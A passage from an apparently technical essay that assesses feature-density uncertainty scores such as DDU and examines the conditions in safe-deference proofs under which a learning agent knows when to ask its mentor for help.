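A tighter guarantee would still depend on the choice of d. Spectral normalisation uses the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which has little to do with meaning. In a 32 by 32 colour photograph with values between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 5.5, and changing a 4 by 4 patch by 0.8 moves it the same distance. The brighter image shows the same scene, while the patch could be a traffic light turning from green to red. The constraint puts the same bounds on how far either change can move the image in feature space.

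Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that stronger bi-Lipschitz regularisation did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates, and they suspect this choice of distance is the reason. They also tested whether the scores could separate a network's correct predictions from its mistakes when image quality declined. On degraded photographs, DDU's density reached an AUROC of 67%, compared with 78% for the entropy of ordinary class probabilities and 85% for an ensemble. On simulated street scenes with changing light and rain, DDU's density reached 47%, slightly worse than chance. These figures can't be attributed to collapse alone, because a density that drops in rain even when the predictions stay correct would also do badly on this test.

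In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) found that the constraint reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as handwritten digits, but not significantly on photographs of 100 classes or on microscope images of tissue. The constraint also made the networks less accurate on altered versions of familiar inputs. Training the network instead to reconstruct its input from the features did not prevent collapse.

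Jimenez and Katzfuss's more recent work suggests that the constraint may be unnecessary. In their tests, spectral normalisation mainly postponed neural collapse to the last layer, and the earlier layers of a network trained without it behaved much the same. They therefore leave the network as it is and fit the density to an earlier layer. For each layer, they compute the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes. Among the layers where this share is above 20%, they choose the one where assigning inputs to the nearest class mean is most accurate.

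They repeated DDU's test of digits against pictures of clothing. Using the earlier layer raised the AUROC of VGG-16, a network without residual connections, from 93% to 100%. A residual network reached 99% whether it used spectral normalisation, the earlier layer, or neither. This weakens Mukhoti and colleagues' evidence for the constraint. Their two networks without it also lacked residual connections, which may explain most of the difference.

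But telling digits from clothing is easy, and the selection rule uses only familiar data. A layer can preserve a lot of variation among cats, such as pose and background, without preserving the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

### When collapse is correct generalisation

A network generalises by placing new inputs among familiar ones, so the collapse treated so far as a defect can also be useful. Every new photograph differs from all the training photographs in some way, and a useful model ignores most of those differences. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks and training data to make predictions insensitive to harmless changes. Requiring the same network to flag those changes works against that design.

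Jacobsen and colleagues call a change to an input a nuisance if an ideal judge would give the same answer before and after it, and semantic if the answer would differ. For an agent, the relevant answer is the right action. Suppose the agent uses the same features to choose its action and compute its density score. If f(x) = f(x′), it takes the same action for both inputs. When the same action is right for both and the agent has learned it for x, the collapse is harmless and saves the mentor a needless question. When the right actions differ, the agent makes a mistake on at least one input, and because both get the same density score, it can't use the score to flag one without flagging the other.

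A network trained on white digits on a black background may map a red seven to the same place as a white one. This invariance to colour is harmless because the digit is still a seven. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the constraint lowered accuracy on coloured digits partly because it forced the network to record colour.

Suppose a pharmacy robot has learned to sort tablets by shape because every tablet in its training data was white. A manufacturer then introduces a red tablet of a familiar shape with ten times the dose. If the robot's features ignore colour, it groups the red tablet with the white ones, and the red tablet gets the same high density score. The game-playing agent studied by Trinh and colleagues would be a similar case, since its features may have left out the coin.

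As in the earlier example of the distant planet and the medical measurement, the agent can't learn from the training data which difference matters, because colour never varies in either set. It would ask about both the red seven and the red tablet if the density is computed over features that preserve colour, and about neither if the features ignore it. Which is better depends on how bad a needless question is compared with a wrong dose.

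In many tasks, the inputs most likely to collapse are also the ones where collapse does the least harm, because things that look alike often call for the same treatment. A robot vacuum cleaner that mistakes a dog for a cat will still steer around it. But collapse can do serious harm when things that look alike need different treatment, as edible and poisonous mushrooms do.

Someone who knows the task can test for harmful invariances. An engineer could photograph pairs of tablets that differ only in colour and compare the distance between their feature vectors with the usual spread among white tablets. With enough examples, the engineer could also use Garrepalli's oracle, a flexible classifier trained on the features, to separate red tablets from white ones. If the classifier can't separate them, adjusting the threshold won't help, and the engineer needs features from an earlier layer, a different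 network or new training data. If it can, the density score may still miss the difference among hundreds of irrelevant directions, so the score needs its own test. These tests cover only the kinds of novelty that someone thought to include.

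## What experiments on density scores test

A score can pass most of the usual tests without reflecting anything the model has learned.

| Experiment | What it measures | Could a pure novelty score do well? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling foreign images from familiar ones | Novelty | Yes |
| Choosing which examples to label | How much new labels improve accuracy | Yes, if unfamiliar examples are useful to learn from |
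| Predicting the model's own errors | Whether its answers are wrong | Only where errors and novelty coincide |
| Enlarging the training set | Whether average density rises with more data | Yes |

### Foreign images

Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The figures are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over 25 runs.

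| Foreign images | Entropy of one network | DDU density | Entropy of the ensemble | Mutual information of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 89.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (varied photographs) | 88.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 90.9 |

So one network with a density did about as well as five networks. DDU did much worse with ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-O as the foreign data. Its AUROC was 59% and 63% for two residual networks and 52% for a network without residual connections. Ensembles of three networks, scored by mutual information, reached 55% to 58%. ImageNet-O consists of images picked because an existing classifier labelled them with high confidence. This puts scores based on class probabilities at a disadvantage, so DDU's small lead over them is weak evidence that it is better.

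More recent results also depend on the data. Hofman and colleagues separate "near" foreign images, which resemble the familiar classes, from "far" ones. On CIFAR-10, DDU reached 90% for near images and 94% for far ones, about the same as an ensemble of ten networks. On ImageNet, it reached 68% for near images and 80% for far ones, while an ordinary classifier reached 78% for both. The best methods, which build a set of plausible predictions from several networks, reached 81% for near images and 83% for far ones. The top-tier rating that Gillis and Trappenberg give DDU therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet. However, Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet without DDU's constraint, which may have put DDU at a disadvantage.

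These benchmarks can't separate novelty from ignorance when the foreign images belong to none of the training classes. A classifier trained only on animals and vehicles can't label a house number correctly, so every foreign image is both novel and unknown. The network labels 96% of the familiar images correctly, so nearly all of them are known. The benchmark therefore contains hardly any images that are novel but known, or familiar but unknown.

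### Choosing what to label

In active learning, a system starts with a few labelled examples, repeatedly picks more from an unlabelled pool, gets their labels and retrains its model. If low density indicates that the model lacks knowledge it could gain from data, labels for low-density examples should teach it more than labels for other examples.

Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labeled images of handwritten digits and added the five images with the lowest density in each round. The network reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels. Choosing by the entropy of the class probabilities took 245 labels. An ensemble took 155 when choosing by mutual information and 185 when choosing by entropy.

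The next experiment used an ambiguous pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 that could plausibly be read in more than one way. Choosing digits to label by density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while choosing by entropy never got above about 50%. Entropy stays high for ambiguous digits however many of them the network has seen, so the system keeps requesting labels that teach it little.

This is good evidence that density differs from a measure of ambiguity, but weaker evidence that it measures knowledge. A pure novelty score would also drop for ambiguous digits once the training set contained enough of them, even if the network had learned nothing from their labels. The comparison also didn't include random selection, the simplest alternative.

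Hofman and colleagues did include random choice of inputs. The table gives the average accuracy over all rounds, in per cent. The last column shows the results of choosing the inputs with the smallest margin, which is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. This is a simple way to choose inputs near a decision boundary.

| Data | Lowest density (DDU) | Random choice | Smallest margin |
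|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of capital letters | 94.3 | 93.4 | 95.9 |
| Artificial data with five classes | 69.3 | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 81.5 |

Choosing examples by density did far worse than choosing them at random on the artificial data. DDU's network still reached 84% with examples chosen by total uncertainty, so the network was not the main cause. A more likely cause is the size of the pool, about 800,000 examples. The hundred lowest-density examples in so large a pool are extreme outliers, and few test examples resemble them. For the letters, the system eventually labels 11,000 of the 16,000 available examples, so the selection rules can differ less in which examples they choose.

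An outlier can be a poor choice for labelling even if the model is ignorant about it, because the value of a label depends on how many other inputs it helps with. An agent deciding whether to ask its mentor, by contrast, has to handle the current input. So neither the failure on artificial data nor the success on digits settles whether low density measures ignorance.

### Predicting errors

Postels and colleagues point out that a score can detect foreign images without taking the predictive model into account, but can't predict that model's errors without doing so. On degraded CIFAR-100 photographs, DDU's density separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 64%, compared with 76% for entropy and 82% for an ensemble. Density did about as badly in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier.

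They also measured how much accuracy improves when a system keeps only the predictions it is most certain about. On their scale, 0 corresponds to a random order and 1 to a perfect one:

| Data | DDU density | Entropy of one network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Degraded CIFAR-100 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Degraded photographs of streets | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
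| Simulated streets in changing light and rain | −0.04 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Postels and colleagues explain that a position in feature space carries some information about whether the answer is right, but also much unrelated information. They report that SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently beat entropy, though on the simulated streets its AUROC was slightly lower, at 85.3% against 85.4%. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and takes its uncertainty from the predictions.

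Some results reported for DDU don't test density. Hofman and colleagues tested selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer. DDU has no measure of total uncertainty, so they used the entropy of its class probabilities, and it did as well as an ordinary classifier on ImageNet.

A score that measures missing knowledge should predict a model's regret, which is the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best possible predictor, rather than its total error. If a model gets 30% of the inputs in some region wrong and the best possible predictor would get 25% wrong, better knowledge could remove only five percentage points of the error. Tests by Paplhám and colleagues showed that a method can detect foreign images well without tracking regret.

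Postels and colleagues describe a different approach, DEUP, which directly predicts a model's error on new data by combining the density from a normalising flow with an estimate of the noise. A predictor trained on observed errors can learn how much density matters for the task, and on the simulated streets it could learn to ignore density. However, the predictor needs labelled examples of the kind of input the agent will meet, and none exist for truly new inputs.

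### Larger training sets

Mukhoti and colleagues ran their experiment with growing training sets on both the digits and CIFAR-10. Density rose with training set size, as the proxy argument requires. For comparison, they measured the mutual information of a five-network ensemble trained on the same sets. All figures are averages over the test images.

| Training data | Log density | Entropy of class probabilities | Mutual information of the ensemble |
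|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the digits | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| 2% of the digits | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.66 | 0.045 |
| 10% of the digits | −1,279 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | −1,715 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | −1,290 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | −325 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Mukhoti and colleagues report that negative log density correlates strongly with the ensemble's mutual information, at 0.81 for the digits and 0.96 for CIFAR-10. But each correlation is computed from only three pairs of averages. With three pairs, any two quantities that both fall at every step have a correlation of at least 0.5, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

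The rise in density doesn't contradict the earlier result that more data from the same distribution leave the density about the same. That result assumed fixed features and an accurate density estimate, and neither assumption holds here.

With 1% of the digits, each class has about 120 training images, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for the 512 features that a network of this type usually has. This problem, described earlier for small classes, probably explains the log densities of around −10¹⁴. More data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Going from 20% to 100% of CIFAR-10 increases the number of images per class from 1,000 to 5,000. If the features were normally distributed and stayed the same, the better covariance estimate alone would raise the average log density of new images by about 170 nats.

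Retraining can also change the scale of the features. Halving all 512 features raises every log density by 512 × ln 2 ≈ 355 nats, even if the network has learned nothing new. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rise comes from learning. Because it compares only averages, it also doesn't show whether low density identifies the particular test images that a network has failed to learn.

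### A worse fit that detects better

If density worked because it gave an accurate probability of seeing each feature vector, a more accurate density should work better. But when Li and colleagues made the fitted covariance matrices gradually more spherical, as described earlier, the less accurate densities worked better. They also compared normalising flows of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, and the flows that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting other photographs.

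Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Familiar inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign inputs with mean 2 and variance 1. The exact density of the familiar inputs detects foreign ones with an AUROC of about 86%. It loses accuracy by flagging familiar inputs far to the left, where foreign inputs rarely occur. A density with its mean wrongly set to −3 fits the familiar inputs much worse, but its score rises steadily from left to right across nearly all the data, and its AUROC is 92%. If the foreign inputs had mean −2 instead, the same wrong density would have an AUROC of only 8%. The best score depends on where the foreign inputs lie, which cannot be determined from even an accurate density of the familiar ones.

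The value of q(z) also depends on how the features are expressed. Suppose the engineer replaces the feature in this example with its percentile among familiar inputs. This loses no information, but the percentiles of familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so every input has the same density and the AUROC falls to 50%. Li and colleagues note that the ratio of foreign to familiar density stays the same, because a change of coordinates changes both densities by the same factor.

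So q(z) can't be read as the probability that an input is familiar, let alone that the model knows the answer. The class probabilities computed from the fitted Gaussians are also unreliable. When Mukhoti and colleagues used the Gaussians to classify CIFAR-10 images, accuracy stayed at about 96%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.2 to 4.1 percentage points. DDU therefore takes its class probabilities from the network's ordinary last layer.

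### Judging uncertainty by density

Some researchers assume in their tests that low density means a lack of knowledge, which is what they should be testing. Mukhoti and colleagues tried DDU on two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. It was confident only near the data, which they call the ideal behaviour. An ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, so it was also confident far from the data. By their standard this is a fault, but the ensemble's confidence may be justified if the pattern continues beyond the crescents.

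The Density Uncertainty Criterion makes the same assumption numerically. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, define it as

DUC = I(−log p(z); σ(y | z)),

the mutual information between the negative log density of a feature vector and the standard deviation that the model gives for its prediction. A high value means that knowing one quantity reveals a lot about the other. They use it to evaluate a new way of training networks that predict the properties of molecules. The new training raised the criterion substantially, while the prediction error and the calibration stayed about the same.

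This is circular as evidence that an uncertainty score measures lack of knowledge. Negative log density would get the highest possible value, whatever the model had learned. The linear regression from earlier would too, even when fitted to a sine wave, because its posterior variance is an exact function of the density of a single Gaussian. A score that identified exactly where a model's errors were large would get a value of zero if those errors were unrelated to density.

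Mutual information also doesn't show the direction of a relationship, so a model that was most certain where data were sparse could score just as high. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and check the direction on maps of the data. They also concede that low density doesn't necessarily mean a large error, and that high density doesn't rule out a systematic one.

Uncertainty that follows density would be useful to chemists, who often have to decide whether to trust a prediction or run a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculation. They don't yet know the prediction's error, but they can compute the density, so it is reasonable to use density as a warning. To show that low density indicates ignorance, someone would have to run the calculation for molecules of both low and high density and compare the prediction errors.

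### Varying rarity and learnability separately

An experiment could separate the two readings by making some inputs rare but easy to learn and others common but hard to learn. Suppose each image shows 30 squares, each randomly black or white, inside a coloured border. For some border colours, the label is the colour of the first square. For others, it is whether the number of black squares is odd or even, a type of rule that standard networks usually fail to learn from examples. A mentor can apply both rules without error, so none of the uncertainty comes from noise.

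| Group | Training images | Expected error on new images | Density if it follows novelty | Density if it follows ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, first-square rule | 49,000 | Near 0% | High | High |
| Common, odd-or-even rule | 49,000 | Near 50% | High | Low |
| Rare, first-square rule | 1,000 | Near 0% | Low | High |
| Rare, odd-or-even rule | 1,000 | Near 50% | Low | Low |

The experimenter would first measure the real error rates on new images, then compare the two middle rows. If low density indicates ignorance, it should single out the common images with the odd-or-even rule, with an AUROC close to 100%. If it indicates novelty, it will single out the rare images, with an AUROC below 50%. The experimenter would also reassign the border colours at random in each run so that no colour happens to favour one result.

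The network would have to learn its features during the experiment. With fixed features, the outcome would be known in advance, because changing the rule leaves the images the same and so can't change a single Gaussian fitted to all of them. With learned features, images whose rule the network has failed to learn might be scattered between the tight clusters of the others and so get a low density. Density would then carry some information about what the network has learned, which would support the ignorance reading.

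A second round could make every group ten times as large and use a rule of medium difficulty, which the network learns from 10,000 examples but not from 1,000. The network's error on this rule would fall, while the rare groups' share of the data would stay the same. A score that measures knowledge should then show less uncertainty about the rule. A density fitted to fixed features would barely change, whereas a pseudo-count would rise tenfold.

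Existing experiments cover parts of this design. The one-dimensional example by Paplhám and colleagues contrasts a region the model can't fit with a sparse one. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* varies the two causes of difficulty separately, but it makes examples hard by shuffling their labels, which a mentor couldn't predict either. Artificial images would show what the score responds to, but someone would still have to label a sample of inputs from a real task to find out how often an agent meets each of the four groups there.

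## What proofs of safe deference require of an uncertainty signal

Experiments show how well a score works on average, but we can learn little from an average about mistakes that can't be undone. Several researchers have instead looked for conditions under which an agent provably avoids such mistakes while asking its mentor less and less often. Their theorems aren't about feature density, but each relies on some signal that the agent uses to decide when to ask, and the proofs show what that signal has to do.

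Without a mentor, no such guarantee is possible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell from its experience which is which. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such irreversible outcomes traps and notes that most methods with proven performance assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable.

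### Asking when hypotheses disagree

Li, Littman and Walsh introduced the "knows what it knows" model in 2008. At each step, the learner receives an input, which an adversary may choose, and either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output, possibly with noise. With high probability, every prediction must be accurate to within a fixed tolerance. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed limit, however long the process runs.

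If there are finitely many hypotheses and no noise, a learner can achieve this by predicting when all the hypotheses that fit the data so far agree, and asking otherwise. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with H hypotheses the learner asks at most H − 1 times. Its predictions are always right if the truth is one of the hypotheses.

The number of questions a learner must ask depends on the hypotheses it considers possible, not on where the data lie. If the output is an unknown weighted sum of d features, the learner has to ask only when the new feature vector is not a weighted sum of those it has already asked about. After at most d questions, it can predict correctly at any distance from the data, whereas a learner relying on a density score would still ask about distant inputs. But if exactly one of a million inputs is dangerous and the learner has no information about which,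 an adversary can force it to ask 999,999 times.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) extends the idea to a mentor whose choices are partly random. The agent keeps a Bayesian posterior over models of the mentor and considers only the most probable ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives to the mentor choosing it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

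Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, A the number of actions and w the prior probability of the true model of the mentor. The agent considers a model if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models at least as probable, itself included. Then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The sum runs over infinitely many steps, so θ_t has to go to zero. The expected number of questions in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is always among those considered, in which case the agent's choices converge to the mentor's. The proof assumes that the true model is in the agent's set, an assumption Cohen and colleagues call a main weakness. It does not assume independent inputs or an environment that resets.

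They also prove that events that are very unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely when the agent takes over, provided the environment responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The bound is extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, it falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is below about 10^(−7,000,000). The rule can perform far better than the bound guarantees. In a simulation, the agent learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients, starting with about half a million models of the mentor. It asked the mentor about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

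### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that seeks reward under pessimistic assumptions. Because it seeks reward, it can be expected to outperform its mentor, unlike an imitator. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

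The agent decides whether to ask the mentor by drawing one model of the world and one of the mentor from its posterior, then computing the reward the modeled mentor would earn in the modeled world. It asks if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero, and that the agent's expected future reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

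Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as a particular kind of accident. Consider a copy of the true world in which all reward stops forever once E happens, and let w_E be the prior probability of this copy. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time through its own choice is at most (1 − β)/w_E. The proof has three steps:

1. Until E happens, the copy and the true world make identical predictions, so no data can make the copy less probable relative to the truth.
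2. The posterior probability of the truth rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the copy therefore stays among the models the agent plans for. Causing E has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or asks.

If w_E is 0.001, β = 0.99999 limits the risk to 1%. The designers don't have to describe or even think of E, but both the true world and the copy must be among the agent's models. For rich sets of models, the agent also can't be computed in practice.

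Kosoy's agent likewise relies on a posterior over possible environments, and lets an adviser choose some of its actions. According to Plaut and colleagues, the proof requires finitely many hypotheses and states, and an adviser who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Under these assumptions, the agent can approach the best possible reward even if the adviser falls short of it. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of states, which is a problem if an agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

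### Asking when the nearest advice is too far away

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian posteriors and use a distance instead, which brings their method closer to a density score. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a at input x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action. The agent never observes μ. The central assumption, local generalisation, is

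|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Applying the mentor's advice for x′ at x may therefore increase the risk by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption isn't enough on its own. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has determined which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a risk of 0.00005 in the middle of the section, falling to zero at its edges, which satisfies the assumption with L = 1. An agent that asks for advice 1,000 times in a million steps gets it for at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others and chooses wrongly about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 0.000025 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would be perfectly safe. This is true even if its questions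 are evenly spread, so that every input lies within about 0.0005 of one with advice.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that goes to zero faces near-certain catastrophe in the long run. To rule this out, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm on some of the mentor's answers, which proposes an action at every step. The agent takes that action only if the mentor chose the same one at a stored input within distance ε of the current input. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the input with the answer.

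The 2025 paper generalizes the proof. Let R be the expected number of steps on which the proposed action differs from the mentor's.

1. When the distance rule makes the agent ask, it takes the mentor's action, so there is no extra risk.
2. When it acts alone, the mentor chose the same action at some input within ε. By local generalisation, the extra risk is at most Lε.
3. If the proposed action is the mentor's action anyway, there is no extra risk. The expected total is therefore at most LεR.
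4. Suppose the agent asks because of distance although the proposal was right. The input is then more than ε away from every earlier input of this kind with the same mentor action. Only on the order of (D/ε)ⁿ such inputs fit into an n-dimensional region of diameter D, so these questions eventually run out. Wrong proposals cause at most R more in expectation, and the learning algorithm has its own limited budget of questions.

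The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance limits how much extra risk each mistake can add. If ε shrinks as T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the planned number of steps, both the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero as T grows.

The 2025 paper also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This comparison is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's performance result, which an agent can satisfy even after falling into a trap, because the mentor could do no better from there.

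### Testing density against the conditions

Together, the theorems place four conditions on the signal:

- It is high wherever acting alone could be disastrous.
- It falls fast enough that asking becomes rare.
- It remains valid on inputs that are not independent draws from the training distribution.
- Either the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, or advice carries over to nearby inputs.

Density fails the first condition when a familiar situation offers an untried action. A cleaning robot may have passed a red button a million times without pressing it. The density of that scene is high, but the robot has no evidence about what the button does. Cohen and Hutter's agent still considers it possible that pressing the button ends all reward, because passing the button isn't evidence against that. Plaut and colleagues' agent would ask before pressing it, because the mentor has never pressed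 it in a similar situation. A density score could also flag the untried action if an engineer fitted a separate density for each action, using only inputs where the mentor chose that action.

The choice of density model matters too. In the earlier example with clusters at −5 and +5, a single Gaussian fitted to all the data peaks at 0, where there are hardly any data, and its density there is 1.6 times that at the cluster centres. A kernel density estimate avoids this problem because it averages bumps centred on the examples. If the average at a point exceeds a threshold, at least one bump must exceed it there too, so at least one example lies within a distance that the engineer can calculate.

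A fixed density threshold also fails to make asking rare, since it keeps flagging the same share of familiar inputs. Adding one answer to a million examples raises the kernel density at that input by only about a millionth of the kernel's peak height, so the agent could ask about the same input again the next day. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs only one answer, because it checks for at least one relevant example within ε. This check uses a pseudo-count with a specified volume, so a threshold on the count of the mentor's answers could meet the condition that a density threshold fails.

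Inputs stop being independent draws once the agent's actions affect what it sees next. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Ross and Bagnell about an imitator with error rate e on the mentor's inputs. If the imitator acts alone for T steps, the bound on its total error is T²e rather than Te, because one error can lead to situations the mentor never entered. An agent that keeps updating its density with its own experience may not detect this drift. Suppose a robot moves by a tenth of ε at each step and adds every input to its data. Each new input is close to the previous ones, so the density can stay high. After 1,000 steps in one direction, the robot is 100ε from the nearest input the mentor has answered, and it may never have asked for help. The robot can avoid this problem by storing only the inputs that the mentor has answered.

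Retraining the feature map causes another problem, because the proof counts questions in one fixed feature space. If the features change after each batch of answers, inputs that were close together can move apart and prompt new questions, and inputs that need different actions can move closer together. Keeping the features fixed avoids this, but then the agent can't correct a distance that turns out to be misleading.

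### What would make advice carry over

The fourth condition is the hardest for a density score to meet, because a density involves no hypotheses about the right action. The score has to rely on the mentor's advice carrying over between inputs with similar features, which a learned feature map doesn't guarantee. If two inputs have the same feature vector but the mentor's advice for one would be dangerous at the other, no value of L satisfies local generalisation. Such feature collapse therefore violates the theorem's assumption as well as making the density score unreliable.

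In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues write that an out-of-distribution detector could supply the distance, and that a suitable representation of the inputs only needs to exist. This makes the assumption look weaker than it is, because such a representation always exists. For example, one could represent each input by 0 or 1, depending on which of two actions the mentor would take. The mentor then takes the same action on any two inputs at distance 0, and local generalisation holds with L = 1. But anyone who could compute this representation would already know what the mentor would do. The hard part is measuring distances in a suitable representation. The 2025 paper acknowledges this by comparing exact distances to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has.

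The 2025 paper discusses a spot on an X-ray image. If the cancer risk jumps at a size of 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are close in size but need different treatment. Plaut and colleagues reply that a more nuanced representation would place them far apart. But whoever builds that representation has to know about the jump or learn it from cases on both sides of 3 mm.

The bi-Lipschitz constraint can transfer the assumption from inputs to features. If advice carries over with constant L for a distance d between inputs, and the feature map satisfies L₁d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, then

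|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L d(x, x′) ≤ (L/L₁)‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

The features then satisfy local generalisation with constant L/L₁, but this constant may be too large to be useful. Suppose two street images differ only in a traffic light and are 5.5 apart in pixel distance, like the pair described earlier, and that driving on at red carries a 50% risk of a crash. L must then be at least 0.09. To keep the extra risk of a single step below 0.001, the agent may rely on advice only within a pixel distance of 0.011. Brightening every pixel by 0.0003 moves an image farther than that, so the agent would ask about practically every image. Dividing by L₁ raises the constant further, to about 6,000 for the 16-layer network considered earlier, whose guaranteed L₁ was about 0.000015.

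An alternative is to train the features to keep different decisions apart. If

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ γ whenever m(x) ≠ m(x′),

then local generalisation holds with L = 1/γ, and advice within a distance smaller than γ is always right. A training loss could push apart pairs of inputs for which the mentor chose different actions. It can do this only for inputs with known answers, however. For the pharmacy robot, which trained only on white tablets, the margin could hold for every training pair and fail for the first red tablet.

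An engineer can check the margin without knowing the probability of catastrophe, by measuring the distance from each input the mentor newly answers to the nearest stored input with a different action. If none of 3,000 independent checks finds a violation, the engineer can be 95% confident that violations affect fewer than 0.1% of such inputs. Over a million steps, that still allows up to about 1,000 violations. The confidence also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as those checked, whereas the theorem requires the assumption to hold for all inputs, including ones an adversary might choose.

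For some machines, physical knowledge could support the assumption directly. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the risk of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance and the mentor always chooses the safest action, local generalisation holds with constant 2L. An engineer who can put an upper limit on how fast a vehicle's crash risk changes with its position and speed could measure distance in those quantities instead of in learned features. This approach is less promising for hazards that can't be assessed without recognising an object, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van.

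### The cost of many dimensions

Even with a perfect distance, the agent may have to ask very often. In the 2025 paper, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, the share of steps on which the agent asks is then T^(−1/(2n+2)):

| Dimensions n | Share of questions in a million steps | Steps needed for a share of 1% |
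|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 6 | 37% | 10²⁸ |
| 512 | 99% | 10²⁰⁵² |

These are upper bounds, so real agents may need fewer questions. The bounds come from counting how many separate points fit into the region where inputs occur, so 512 features that vary in only a few directions would behave like a space of few dimensions. Training often compresses features in this way, but this compression can also remove the differences that the mentor's advice depends on.

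Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded mentor decisions at the start, so that it doesn't have to explore the whole region by asking the mentor. If the features really fill 512 dimensions, no set of recordings would be large enough, because it takes at least 10⁵¹² examples to cover a ball so that every point is within a twentieth of the ball's diameter from an example.

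## Density scores as a trigger for asking

An agent should ask its mentor when the loss it expects the mentor to avert exceeds the cost of the question. Suppose an error at some input costs s, the agent errs there with probability p_A and the mentor with probability p_M, and a question costs c. The agent should then ask if

s(p_A − p_M) > c.

Feature density is none of these four quantities. At most, it is evidence about p_A. Three decisions, each with a question that costs $1, show how much the other terms matter:

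| Decision | Cost of an error | Agent errs | Mentor errs | Loss averted | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tablet to dispense | $10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | $9 | Yes |
| Which basket a sock goes in | $2 | 40% | 5% | $0.70 | No |
| How a coin will land | $100 | 50% | 50% | $0 | No |

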